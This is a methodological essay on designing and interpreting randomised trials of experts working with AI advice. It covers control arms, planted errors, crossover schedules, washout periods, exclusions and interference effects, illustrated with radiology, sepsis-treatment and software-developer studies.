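Some trials let experts choose whether to consult an AI, while others show its output on every case. When access is optional, the trial measures the effect of offering the AI, averaged over experts who do and don't use it. The difference between offering the AI and using it hardly mattered in Goh and colleagues' first trial, because all 22 physicians in the AI arm whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4. It matters more in the automation-bias trial described earlier, where about 30% of the physicians never consulted the AI.

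Researchers also choose between a real system and scripted advice. A real system makes realistic mistakes, but often on cases that experts get wrong too. Cusacovich and colleagues also ran their AI, unseen, during the unaided consultations to measure this overlap. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, assisted doctors gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see the suggestion gave one in 19 of 47 (40%), so most of the apparent deference to the AI would have happened without it. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

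Scripted advice solves this problem because the same case can appear with correct advice in one arm and a planted error in the other. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used this design to compare GPT-4o's own recommendations with a version that had errors planted in half of the cases. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant. The physicians had 75 minutes and could also use their usual references. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

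The planted errors lowered the overall score by an adjusted 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors, an adjusted loss of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Because both arms had an AI, physicians could not tell from its presence which arm they were in.

If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the overall score on those cases fell by about 28 points. The 14-point average drop therefore depends on the researchers' decision to plant errors in half of the cases. If only 10% of cases contained errors and scores on those cases fell by the same amount, the average would drop by only 2.8 points. Scores on those cases might fall further, though, because physicians may check a mostly accurate system less carefully.

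Where the AI's errors fall in the sequence of items matters too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. In each condition with AI, GPT-4's advice was right on 16 of 20 items. The first five were always correct, so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI. All four errors therefore fell among the last 15 items, where the AI was right 73% of the time. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment similarly began with a run of correct suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions after the first ten were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

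A run of correct advice gives people reason to trust the AI more than its later accuracy warrants. Both experiments may therefore overstate how readily people follow errors that come at unpredictable times. A trial meant to predict ordinary use should randomise when the errors occur.

### Separating content from format

Advice has content, such as a diagnosis, and a format, such as a bare label or a written argument. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that trials with physicians have mostly neglected how the model's explanations influence decisions. A factorial design can measure this influence by varying two or more features of the advice in every combination.

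Chen and colleagues tested AI assistance with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, with both, and with neither. Participants worked under all four conditions and also without AI. The results below are averaged over the tutors and the online workers.

| Advice | Accuracy | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 53% |
| Label alone | 72.3% | 71% |
| Label and reasons | 73.7% | 77% |
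| Label and highlighting | 73.5% | 72% |
| Label, reasons and highlighting | 74.9% | 78% |

Accuracy was 1.4 points higher with reasons than without them, both when highlighting was absent (73.7% against 72.3%) and when it was present (74.9% against 73.5%). The design uses both comparisons to estimate the effect of reasons, and the same answers also give the effect of highlighting. Neither feature had a significant effect on accuracy. The design can also show whether the two features work better together than separately, and here they did not. But reasons did make participants significantly more likely to follow the AI's errors, by about 6 points. The AI was equally accurate in all four combinations, so this difference comes from the format.

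Researchers can also add one part of the AI assistance at a time. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested AI models that first detect a few recognisable features, such as a striped chest, and then use them to classify an image or email. They randomly assigned online participants to work without AI, with the AI's label, with the label and the detected features, or with features that they could also correct. Accuracy in these four arms was 73%, 79%, 82% and 83% in an experiment with photographs of two sparrow species, and 76%, 81%, 83% and 83% in one with fraudulent and legitimate emails. The three arms with AI did not differ significantly in either experiment, so there is little evidence that showing the features, or letting participants correct them, improved accuracy beyond the label alone.

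In the sepsis trial, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, content and format changed together. In late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians decided how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with drugs to raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

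The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive advice as a single recommended treatment, a list of two or three options to consider, or a list of one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice, and the last row below shows those decisions.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
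| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians did significantly better when shown a recommended treatment than when shown options to avoid, with about twice the adjusted odds of an optimal choice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.1 times). No format differed significantly from having no advice. The recommended treatment had the smallest p-value in that comparison, 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons.

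A list of treatments to avoid contains different information from a recommendation, so the trial can't show whether the information or its presentation made the difference. Researchers could separate the two effects by scripting good and bad advice in every format.

Hiding the advice on one case made a fourth group of physicians unnecessary. Physicians chose the exact recommended plan 26.8% of the time when they saw it, and the unaided decisions show that they would have chosen it about 8.0% of the time without seeing it. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring plan in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% of unaided decisions. This increase could be due to chance, but neighbouring plans were far more often optimal than more distant ones. Physicians may therefore have improved on bad advice by adapting it, which would not show up in a trial that recorded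 only whether they accepted the advice.

### What the control arm receives

The measured benefit of an AI depends on what the control arm has instead. Suppose radiologists score 75% with only the X-ray, 78% when they also have their usual reference works, and 80.5% when the AI is added to both. The measured benefit is then 5.5 points if the control arm has only the X-ray, but 2.5 points if it also has the reference works. Cusacovich and colleagues told their doctors not to use outside diagnostic aids in either condition. They say this isolates the AI's effect but does not represent ordinary practice, where doctors can look things up. The 12.3-point gain they measured might have been smaller if doctors in the control condition could have used a search engine.

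Goh and colleagues used the more demanding comparison. In their first trial, held in late 2023, both arms could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, but the control arm was told not to use language models. The physicians had an hour for their cases, which came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two graders marked each answer without knowing which arm it came from.

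Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points. The 2-point gain reported earlier could be due to chance, but its confidence interval also includes a moderate benefit. The physicians with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case, but this too could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

Their second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2025), had the same kind of control arm but asked 92 physicians how to manage the patients in five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review, reports that scores were 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The physicians with GPT-4 also took about 119 seconds longer per case, which may explain some of the gain.

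GPT-4 may have helped as much with diagnosing patients as with managing them. The two gains differ by 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 12, which is compatible with equal effects. The trials also used different cases and scoring rubrics.

If experts already work with an older tool, that tool belongs in the control arm. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A hospital that wants to replace its detection software needs to know whether radiologists do better with the new system than with the current one, which a comparison with unaided radiologists would not show.

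### Secret use of chatbots

Anyone in a control arm who has internet access can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If 4 of the 12 unaided radiologists secretly used an equally good AI, the control arm's average would rise from 75% to about 76.8%, and the measured benefit would fall from 5.5 points to 3.7.

The practitioners suggested monitoring the control arm, blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and keeping the arms apart. Goh and colleagues had study staff supervise every session, in person or remotely. Some practitioners favoured an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. A prize for the best score makes participants try harder but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

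The practitioners also proposed excluding control participants who secretly used AI, but this can bias the result. These participants may be less skilled than the rest, or keener on AI, and similar people would remain in the AI arm, where using it was allowed. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use participants' admissions of secret use to estimate how much it diluted the effect.

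### Experts who refuse to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found it increasingly hard to recruit software developers for its trials. In its first study, from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025 it began a second study with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. The developers described each task they planned to do, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI for it.

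METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

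Random assignment was still fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but these tasks no longer represented their work. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will show a saving of 10%. In METR's second study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true savings are probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of their size.

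After the random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, and the trial would underestimate the AI's benefit. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

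METR is considering changes including higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it would make recruitment even harder and the estimate less precise. As physicians come to depend on AI, trials with them may run into the same problem, since those who agree to work without AI may be those who benefit least from it.

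### Models that change during a trial

A company may update its AI while a trial is running. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants in the AI arm at the same stage, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the AI arm mixes two treatments.

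The usual precaution is to obtain a fixed version from the provider and record its identifier. In the trial with simulated patients, the software received no updates or bug fixes after the trial started. But it relied on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI runs, so the underlying models could have changed even though the software was fixed.

### Unequal exclusions

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but they may not stay so if people drop out at different rates. Suppose 4 of the 12 unaided radiologists find the work tedious and give up, and these four would have scored 66%. The remaining eight average 79.5%. If all 12 assisted radiologists finish with an average of 80.5%, the AI appears to add 1 percentage point instead of 5.5.

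Exclusions by the researchers can have the same effect. Bogani and colleagues recruited 551 people for their sparrow experiment and excluded 209, nearly all of whom had failed at least one of two attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the arm without AI, 38 saw the label, 19 saw the label and features, and 9 could also correct the features. The checks were written instructions on the screen. The researchers suggest that participants without AI may have overlooked them because they were not used to finding text there.

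As a result, the arm without AI kept at most 40% of its participants, while the arm that could correct the features kept at least 80%. This could distort the comparison in either direction. If people who read instructions carefully are also better at telling sparrows apart, the 73% accuracy without AI is too high and the experiment understates the AI's benefit. If the people who missed the instructions were concentrating on the birds, the experiment may overstate it.

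The exclusions also led the researchers to stop assigning participants at random after the first 400. They placed the remaining 151 in whichever arms still needed people. The results did not change when they analysed only the first 400, which suggests that the non-random placements did not distort the findings. However, this check does not address the unequal exclusions, which had already occurred among the first 400.

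Another analysis dropped 30 of the 86 participants who could correct the features, because they never did so. Accuracy in that arm rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than in the label-only arm. But the label-only arm also contained people who would have ignored the option to correct features, and the analysis kept them. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that those who used the option may have been more motivated. They doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion had no effect in the email experiment.

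Attention checks are safer before random assignment, when all participants still see the same screen. The assigned condition then cannot affect who fails, and everyone who passes can stay in the analysis.

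## Ordering cases when each expert works with and without AI

In a crossover design, each expert works both with and without the AI, in an order the researchers assign. Experts serve as their own controls, so differences in skill between them largely cancel out, as they do when researchers randomise single readings.

Agarwal and colleagues chose this approach because they paid their radiologists market rates, and a parallel design would have needed too many radiologists to detect anything but a very large effect. When they compared different radiologists, using only the first condition each one worked in, the standard error was about 4.5 times as large as in the full analysis. Having only an eighth of the data accounts for a factor of 2.9, and differences between the radiologists probably explain much of the rest.

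The drawback is that practice, fatigue and the first condition can all affect performance in the second.

### New cases or the same cases twice

Researchers can have each expert judge different cases with and without AI, or judge the same cases twice. If radiologists read different X-rays each time, they can't remember one from an earlier reading. But one set of X-rays may be harder than the other, so each set has to appear with the AI for some radiologists and without it for others.

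Having each radiologist read the same X-rays with and without AI removes differences in both difficulty and skill from the comparison. It also gives an assisted and an unaided decision by the same radiologist on the same patient, which researchers need to study how people revise their opinions. The FDA notes that having every reader judge every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. However, each radiologist in the example would do 240 readings instead of 120, and might recognise some of the X-rays the second time.

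### A schedule for the X-ray trial

Suppose the researchers choose different cases. They randomly split the 120 X-rays into sets A and B, each with 30 diseased and 30 healthy patients, and randomly assign six radiologists to each of four sequences.

| Sequence | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without AI | Set B with AI |
| 2 | Set B without AI | Set A with AI |
| 3 | Set A with AI | Set B without AI |
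| 4 | Set B with AI | Set A without AI |

This is counterbalancing, which spreads orders and case sets evenly across the conditions. Half of the 24 radiologists read each set with the AI and half without it, and half start with the AI. Software also shuffles the X-rays within each set separately for each radiologist, so that no X-ray always comes at the end of a session, when people are tired. If the researchers have ranked the radiologists by baseline score and divided them into groups of four, they can assign one member of each group to each sequence.

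Dropping some of the sequences can undo the balance. If the trial used only sequences 1 and 4, every unaided reading would come from set A. If set B were 4 points easier, the AI would look 4 points better than it is. Using only sequences 1 and 3 would still give a fair estimate of the AI's effect, but set A would always come first, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from a difference in difficulty between the sets.

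### Practice cancels out, but carryover does not

Suppose the AI truly adds 5.5 points, and practice adds 3 points to every score in the second session. Suppose also that radiologists who start with the AI learn from it, perhaps to spot a subtle sign of disease that it keeps flagging, and that this adds 2 points to their later unaided readings. This lasting effect of an earlier condition is called carryover.

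| Order | First session | Second session | Assisted minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI second | 75.0% | 75 + 5.5 + 3 = 83.5% | 8.5 points |
| AI first | 80.5% | 75 + 3 + 2 = 80.0% | 0.5 points |

The average of 8.5 and 0.5 is 4.5 points, which is 1 point too low. Writing *τ* for the AI's effect, *π* for practice and *κ* for carryover shows why:

AI second: *τ* + *π*

AI first: *τ* − *π* − *κ*

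average: *τ* − *κ*/2

When half the radiologists start with the AI and half start without it, practice raises the unaided scores of the first group and the assisted scores of the second, so its effect cancels out in the average difference between assisted and unaided scores. Carryover from the AI affects only the radiologists who start with it, so half of that effect remains in the average.

Carryover can also make the AI look better than it is. If radiologists get used to the AI searching the image and search less carefully without it, their later unaided scores might fall by 2 points. The trial would then report a benefit of 6.5 points. A break between sessions might restore their old habits, but it is unlikely to make them forget a useful sign they have learned to look for.

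The effect of practice cancels fully only if the two orders are weighted equally. If a coin toss decided each radiologist's order, 14 might get the AI second and 10 first. Even with no carryover, averaging over all 24 would give 6.0 points instead of 5.5. Researchers can avoid this by assigning equal numbers to each order in advance, or by taking the midpoint of the two orders' averages.

Trials should report the results for each order, because a single average hides how far apart they are. However, readers can't identify the cause from the two differences alone. If AI adds 4.5 points, practice adds 4 points to whichever condition comes second, and there is no carryover, the differences would also be 8.5 points when AI comes second and 0.5 when it comes first.

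### Why tests for carryover are weak

In principle, researchers can detect carryover by adding each radiologist's two scores and comparing the totals between the two groups. In the example, the total is 160.5 for those who start with the AI and 158.5 for those who start without it. Both totals include the effect of the AI once and the effect of practice once, so the 2-point difference must be carryover.

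But this test compares different people, so differences in skill matter again, and they count double because each radiologist's skill affects both scores. With the spread of skill assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the 2-point carryover only about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 2,400 radiologists. A small trial that reports "no significant carryover" is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

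Using only the first session when a test finds carryover can make the estimate worse, even though carryover can't affect that session. In a small trial, a significant test result often means that the better radiologists happened to start in the same condition. If they started with the AI, the first session compares stronger radiologists with AI to weaker ones without it, which exaggerates the AI's benefit.

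I think researchers should instead decide before the trial whether a large carryover is plausible. If experts are likely to learn something lasting from the AI, a parallel design is safer, even though it needs more people.

### More than two conditions

Four conditions can come in 24 different orders, and five can come in 120. Few trials have enough experts to use them all. A Latin square selects a small number of orders in which every condition appears once in each position. Here is one for no AI (N), an AI's label (L), a label with reasons (R) and a label with highlighting (H):

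| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | L | H | R |
| 2 | L | R | N | H |
| 3 | R | H | L | N |
| 4 | H | N | R | L |

In this square, each condition also comes directly after every other condition exactly once. Rotating the order N, L, R, H would also produce a Latin square, but the label would come directly after the unaided round in three of the four orders and never directly after the other two conditions. Any effect of having just worked without AI would then mostly affect the results for the label.

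Chen and colleagues, who gave tutors and online workers different forms of advice from GPT-4, write that each condition appeared in each position equally often. But they also describe the orders as permutations of four conditions, and their participants worked under five, so it is unclear whether the round without AI also changed position. If it always came first, the comparisons among the four kinds of advice would still be fair, but practice could have added to the apparent benefit of AI.

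### How long to wait before showing a case again

When experts judge the same cases twice, researchers usually leave a gap between the readings, called a washout, so that they forget the first reading. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and says that longer gaps may be advisable. It asks developers who want a different gap to support it with data.

Its guidance also describes a two-session schedule for such trials. In the first session, each reader judges half of the cases without the AI and the other half with it. In the second, the reader swaps the halves. Any general effect of a session then cancels out, although having two sessions adds some random variation. The guidance recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions, and suggests Latin squares as one way to do it.

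The FDA considers this crossover suitable for software that readers can consult at any time while they look at the image. For software that readers consult only after forming an opinion, it also accepts a sequential design, the answer-first procedure described earlier. This design needs no washout, because readers are supposed to remember the case. But they may be less thorough in the unaided reading because they know they will get a second look. To counter this, the guidance suggests ending a random share of the cases after the unaided reading, without telling readers which ones until they have answered.

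Researchers have often been less careful than this. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 imaging experiments published between 1973 and 2016. In 68 of them, memory of an earlier reading could have affected the results. Thirty of these ordered the conditions in a way that limits the problem, and 15 put at least one condition in the same position for every reader. The median gap between readings was 14 days, half of what the FDA now recommends. For 36 of the 68, the published report didn't explain how the researchers handled the order of conditions, the order of images or the gap.

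There is little evidence on how well experts remember cases. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists looked at 120 slides and later judged sets that mixed 60 of those slides with 60 new ones. They recalled 40% of the old slides after two weeks and 31% after four. The published summary doesn't give the share of new slides they wrongly thought they had seen, so some of the apparent recall may be guesswork.

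A more recent study suggests that false memories are common. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) had 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays without telling them that a memory test would follow. After a median of 35 hours, the radiologists said they remembered 50% of the returning patients, but also 20% of patients they had never seen. If 20% of the returning patients would also have felt familiar by chance, the radiologists truly recognised only about 37%. However, the returning patients appeared in new X-rays, and an identical image might be easier to recognise.

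Earlier studies reviewed by Haygood and colleagues had similar results. Memory for medical images was only slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and one study found no conscious memory after 50 days. People forget most ordinary pictures within the first month but may still recognise the rest a year later.

A trial can still give a useful estimate if experts remember a fair number of the AI's answers. Suppose the 24 radiologists read all 120 X-rays twice, and half of their unaided readings come after an assisted reading of the same X-ray. Suppose they remember the AI's answer on 30% of those X-rays and use it as well as if it were on the screen. Their average unaided score would rise by 0.5 × 0.3 × 5.5 = 0.8 points, so the trial would report a benefit of 4.7 points instead of 5.5. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because recognising an image is easier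 than remembering what an AI predicted for it. Radiologists may also remember their own first answers, which could make the two readings more alike and hide both benefits and harms.

A long washout also gives participants more time to drop out. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* describes a crossover in which doctors judged images of the cervix with and without a laboratory result, six weeks apart. Of the 71 doctors who enrolled, only 38 completed both surveys. Even a long washout can't replace counterbalancing. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, four neuroradiologists read brain scans in a bright room and then, more than six months later, in a normally dim one. They had probably forgotten the scans by then, but all four had used the bright room first.

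### Three designs in one experiment

Agarwal and colleagues dealt with the problems of practice and memory by combining three designs. Their 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. They did each reading under one of four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had access only to the X-ray.

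For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they saw 50 examples of the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
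|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 159 | 33 | 35 |
| Patients per radiologist | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Readings per radiologist | 60 | 240 | 100 |
| Schedule | 15 new patients in each condition, conditions in random order | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | All patients without AI, then all again with AI |

In design 1, no radiologist saw a patient twice, so memory of a patient could not affect the results. But this design can't show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changes with the AI. Design 2 can, as long as radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions. In each session, a radiologist read 15 patients' cases in each condition, and the patients moved to different conditions in the next session. The researchers recruited staff from a Vietnamese hospital group because they needed a partner that could keep radiologists in the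 study for months. In design 3, all the unaided readings came first, so nobody could remember an AI prediction during them. But the effect of a second look at the patient could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

The two-week gap in design 2 is shorter than the FDA recommends, but the researchers checked whether it was long enough. Radiologists' answers moved towards an AI prediction they saw in the current session, but not towards one they had seen for the same patient in the previous session. This is good evidence that they didn't carry the AI's predictions over, though they may still have remembered the patients or their own earlier answers.

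Agarwal and colleagues report no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality, though radiologists became faster with practice. In design 2, they took about 80 seconds less per patient in the last session than in the first. Their average error was also about a tenth lower, which may reflect practice or memory. These changes should not distort the comparison between conditions, because the conditions were spread over all four sessions. The AI's effect also did not differ significantly between sessions.

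### What the AI changed

The right answers came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, who read every X-ray with the clinical history and without the AI. A finding counted as present if the average of their stated probabilities was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues measured a radiologist's error as the difference between the radiologist's stated probability and the right answer, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. A radiologist who says 20% for a patient without the finding has an error of 0.2.

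Radiologists' average error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Adding the AI increased it by 0.003 (standard error 0.004), so the data are compatible with no effect and rule out a large one. Adding the clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%. The AI also made radiologists about 4% slower.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference standards. Two of these came from the unaided readings of other radiologists in the experiment.

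| Reference standard | Share of radiologists less accurate than the AI | Change in average error with AI (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, yes or no | 78% | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Specialists, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 (0.004) |
| Specialists' average probability | not reported | −0.006 (0.003) |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.008 (0.004) |
| Other participants, X-ray alone | 48% | +0.019 (0.004) |

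AI assistance has no large benefit under any of the standards, but the AI outperforms most radiologists only under some of them. Using other unaided participants' answers as the standard may introduce bias, because those answers reflect the habits of unaided radiologists and could lower the scores of anyone who moves towards the AI. Even so, the claim that most radiologists would do better to copy the AI depends on trusting the five specialists.

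The average hides the gains and losses mentioned earlier. With AI, radiologists made smaller errors when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but larger errors and more wrong decisions when its prediction was in the middle of the scale. The decisions are more convincing evidence than the errors, because the error measure favours extreme answers. If 30% of similar patients have a disease, a radiologist who says 30% has an expected error of 0.42, while one who says 0% has an expected error of 0.30.

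The researchers also sorted the readings by the radiologist's answer without the AI. The AI helped where radiologists had been unsure and hurt where they had confidently ruled the finding out. Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. A radiologist who first says 50% has an error of 0.5 whatever the right answer is, so even a second unaided reading would tend to be better. After a confident and correct first answer, a second reading has more room to get worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

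### Why good predictions did not help

Agarwal and colleagues based the explanation given earlier, too little weight and double counting, on a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own opinion. Apart from a constant, the model is:

log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without AI

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds of disease. Someone who combined everything correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.87. When the AI's evidence seemed to justify tripling the odds, the radiologists raised them by only about a third (3^0.26 ≈ 1.33).

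Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why AI assistance made some decisions worse. A radiologist who interprets the AI's evidence correctly but underuses it still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. For the AI to make a decision worse, the radiologist has to misjudge what its prediction adds. For example, a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow in an image might expect the AI to predict a probability above 30%, and should then find a prediction of 30% mildly reassuring. They could instead mistake it for further reason to suspect disease, because only about 15% of the specialists' answers were positive.

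The data fit this account. When the AI's predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although combining the AI's evidence with their own correctly would have lowered them. Two models in which radiologists allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own fitted clearly worse than a model in which they treat the two as independent. The researchers had not registered this comparison of models in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the average effects.

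### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement, a hospital might do better to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this for cloudy areas in the lungs. Their rule uses the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an assisted radiologist. It minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and radiologists' time, which is valued at about $10 per patient.

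If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, up to about half, and most of these go to radiologists who don't see the AI's prediction. The division that makes the fewest costly errors does better than having unaided radiologists read everything, and it also saves about $5 of the $10 per patient. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the rule at $10,000 per missed diagnosis would instead leave 21% of cases to the AI alone and send the rest to assisted radiologists.

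The researchers calculated these gains from the experiment's data and did not test the rule in a new trial. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI had not settled. The result also depends on how these radiologists used this particular AI after a short introduction, and better training could make assistance worthwhile in more cases.

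## How repeated use of AI changes the measured effect

Experts change how they use an AI as they get used to it. In the hospital study of blood clots, for example, radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings over time. A trial that takes one afternoon measures the AI's effect on new users, and that effect may not last.

Seeing the AI on some cases can also change how experts decide other cases, which is a form of interference. If researchers randomise each reading separately, a radiologist's reading of the 80th X-ray may depend on how often the AI appeared on the first 79 and how often it was right. This resembles carryover in a crossover trial, but it can affect every reading after the first because the conditions alternate so quickly. The radiologists in such a trial see the AI on only about half of the X-rays, whereas a hospital that buys it will probably show it on all of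 them.

### Three models of how experts adapt

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) presents three models of a judge who has a decision in mind for each defendant and sometimes sees an algorithm's recommendation. If the two differ, the judge switches to the recommendation with some probability, called the judge's responsiveness. The models differ in how earlier cases affect this probability.

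In the exposure model, judges become more responsive to recommendations as they see them in a larger share of cases. Raji and Liu reason that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who only sometimes gets a recommendation may stick to old habits even when given one. In the limited-capacity model, judges become less responsive as they see more "high risk" predictions, because they can act on only a limited number. In the loss-of-trust model, they become less responsive as they see more of the algorithm's mistakes. This model applies only where judges learn about a mistake before their next decision, which is rare in bail hearings.

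For example, suppose the algorithm would jail 10 percentage points more defendants than the judge would alone. The effect of the recommendations on the jailing rate is then 10 points times the judge's responsiveness. Suppose also that half of the predictions are "high risk" and a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. With invented values for responsiveness, the long-run effects are:

| Model | Responsiveness | Effect with AI on every case | Effect with AI on half |
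|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.3 + 0.4 × share of earlier cases with AI | 7 points | 5 points |
| Limited capacity | 0.5 − 0.4 × share of earlier cases with a "high risk" prediction shown | 3 points | 4 points |
| Loss of trust | 0.5 − 0.4 × share of earlier cases with a wrong recommendation shown | 4 points | 4.5 points |

A trial that randomises single cases would therefore underestimate the algorithm's influence in the exposure model and overestimate it in the other two. Influence here means the effect on how many defendants the judge jails, and a larger effect could mean better or worse decisions.

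Raji and Liu also applied their models to data from the Dane County bail trial, where a judge saw risk scores in half of the hearings. They kept the real cases and treated the judge's recorded decisions as what simulated judges would do without scores. They then compared two arrangements, one in which two simulated judges each got scores in half of their cases, and another in which one judge always got scores and the other never did. Changing who got scores, and how often, changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.

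This re-analysis shows what would happen if the exposure model were true, but it is not evidence that the real judge behaved that way. The trial's overall effect on bail decisions was close to zero, so an effect ten times as large could still be small. The judge had also already seen the scores in about half of the recorded decisions, so those were not really unaided.

Imai and colleagues had tested the same trial for interference and found no evidence of it. Raji and Liu argue that this test could not have detected the kind of interference they describe. The test reshuffled which cases came with scores but kept the overall share the same. After enough cases, a judge has seen scores in about half of them whatever the order, so the judge's responsiveness would be nearly the same in every reshuffling.

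A better test would vary the share of cases in which each judge sees a score. Researchers could randomly assign some judges to see scores in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all, and then randomly choose which of each judge's cases include a score. If judges with more exposure respond differently to a score, there is interference. This test was not possible in the Dane County trial because it had only one judge.

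### Withholding advice on some cases

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* provides experimental evidence of interference. The analysis covers 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, answering each question before seeing an AI's advice. One group got advice on every question. For the other group, the AI gave no advice on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups got advice under the same rules on the last two questions, so any difference between the groups on those questions could come only from what happened earlier.

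Participants who rated their own financial skills highly switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given it. The other participants switched slightly less often if the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68.1% versus 73.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. The difference in effect between the two kinds of participant was statistically significant.

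The result for the self-rated experts fits the idea of limited capacity. They also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). If professionals react the same way, a trial that provides AI advice on only some cases will overestimate how readily they follow it when it is always available.

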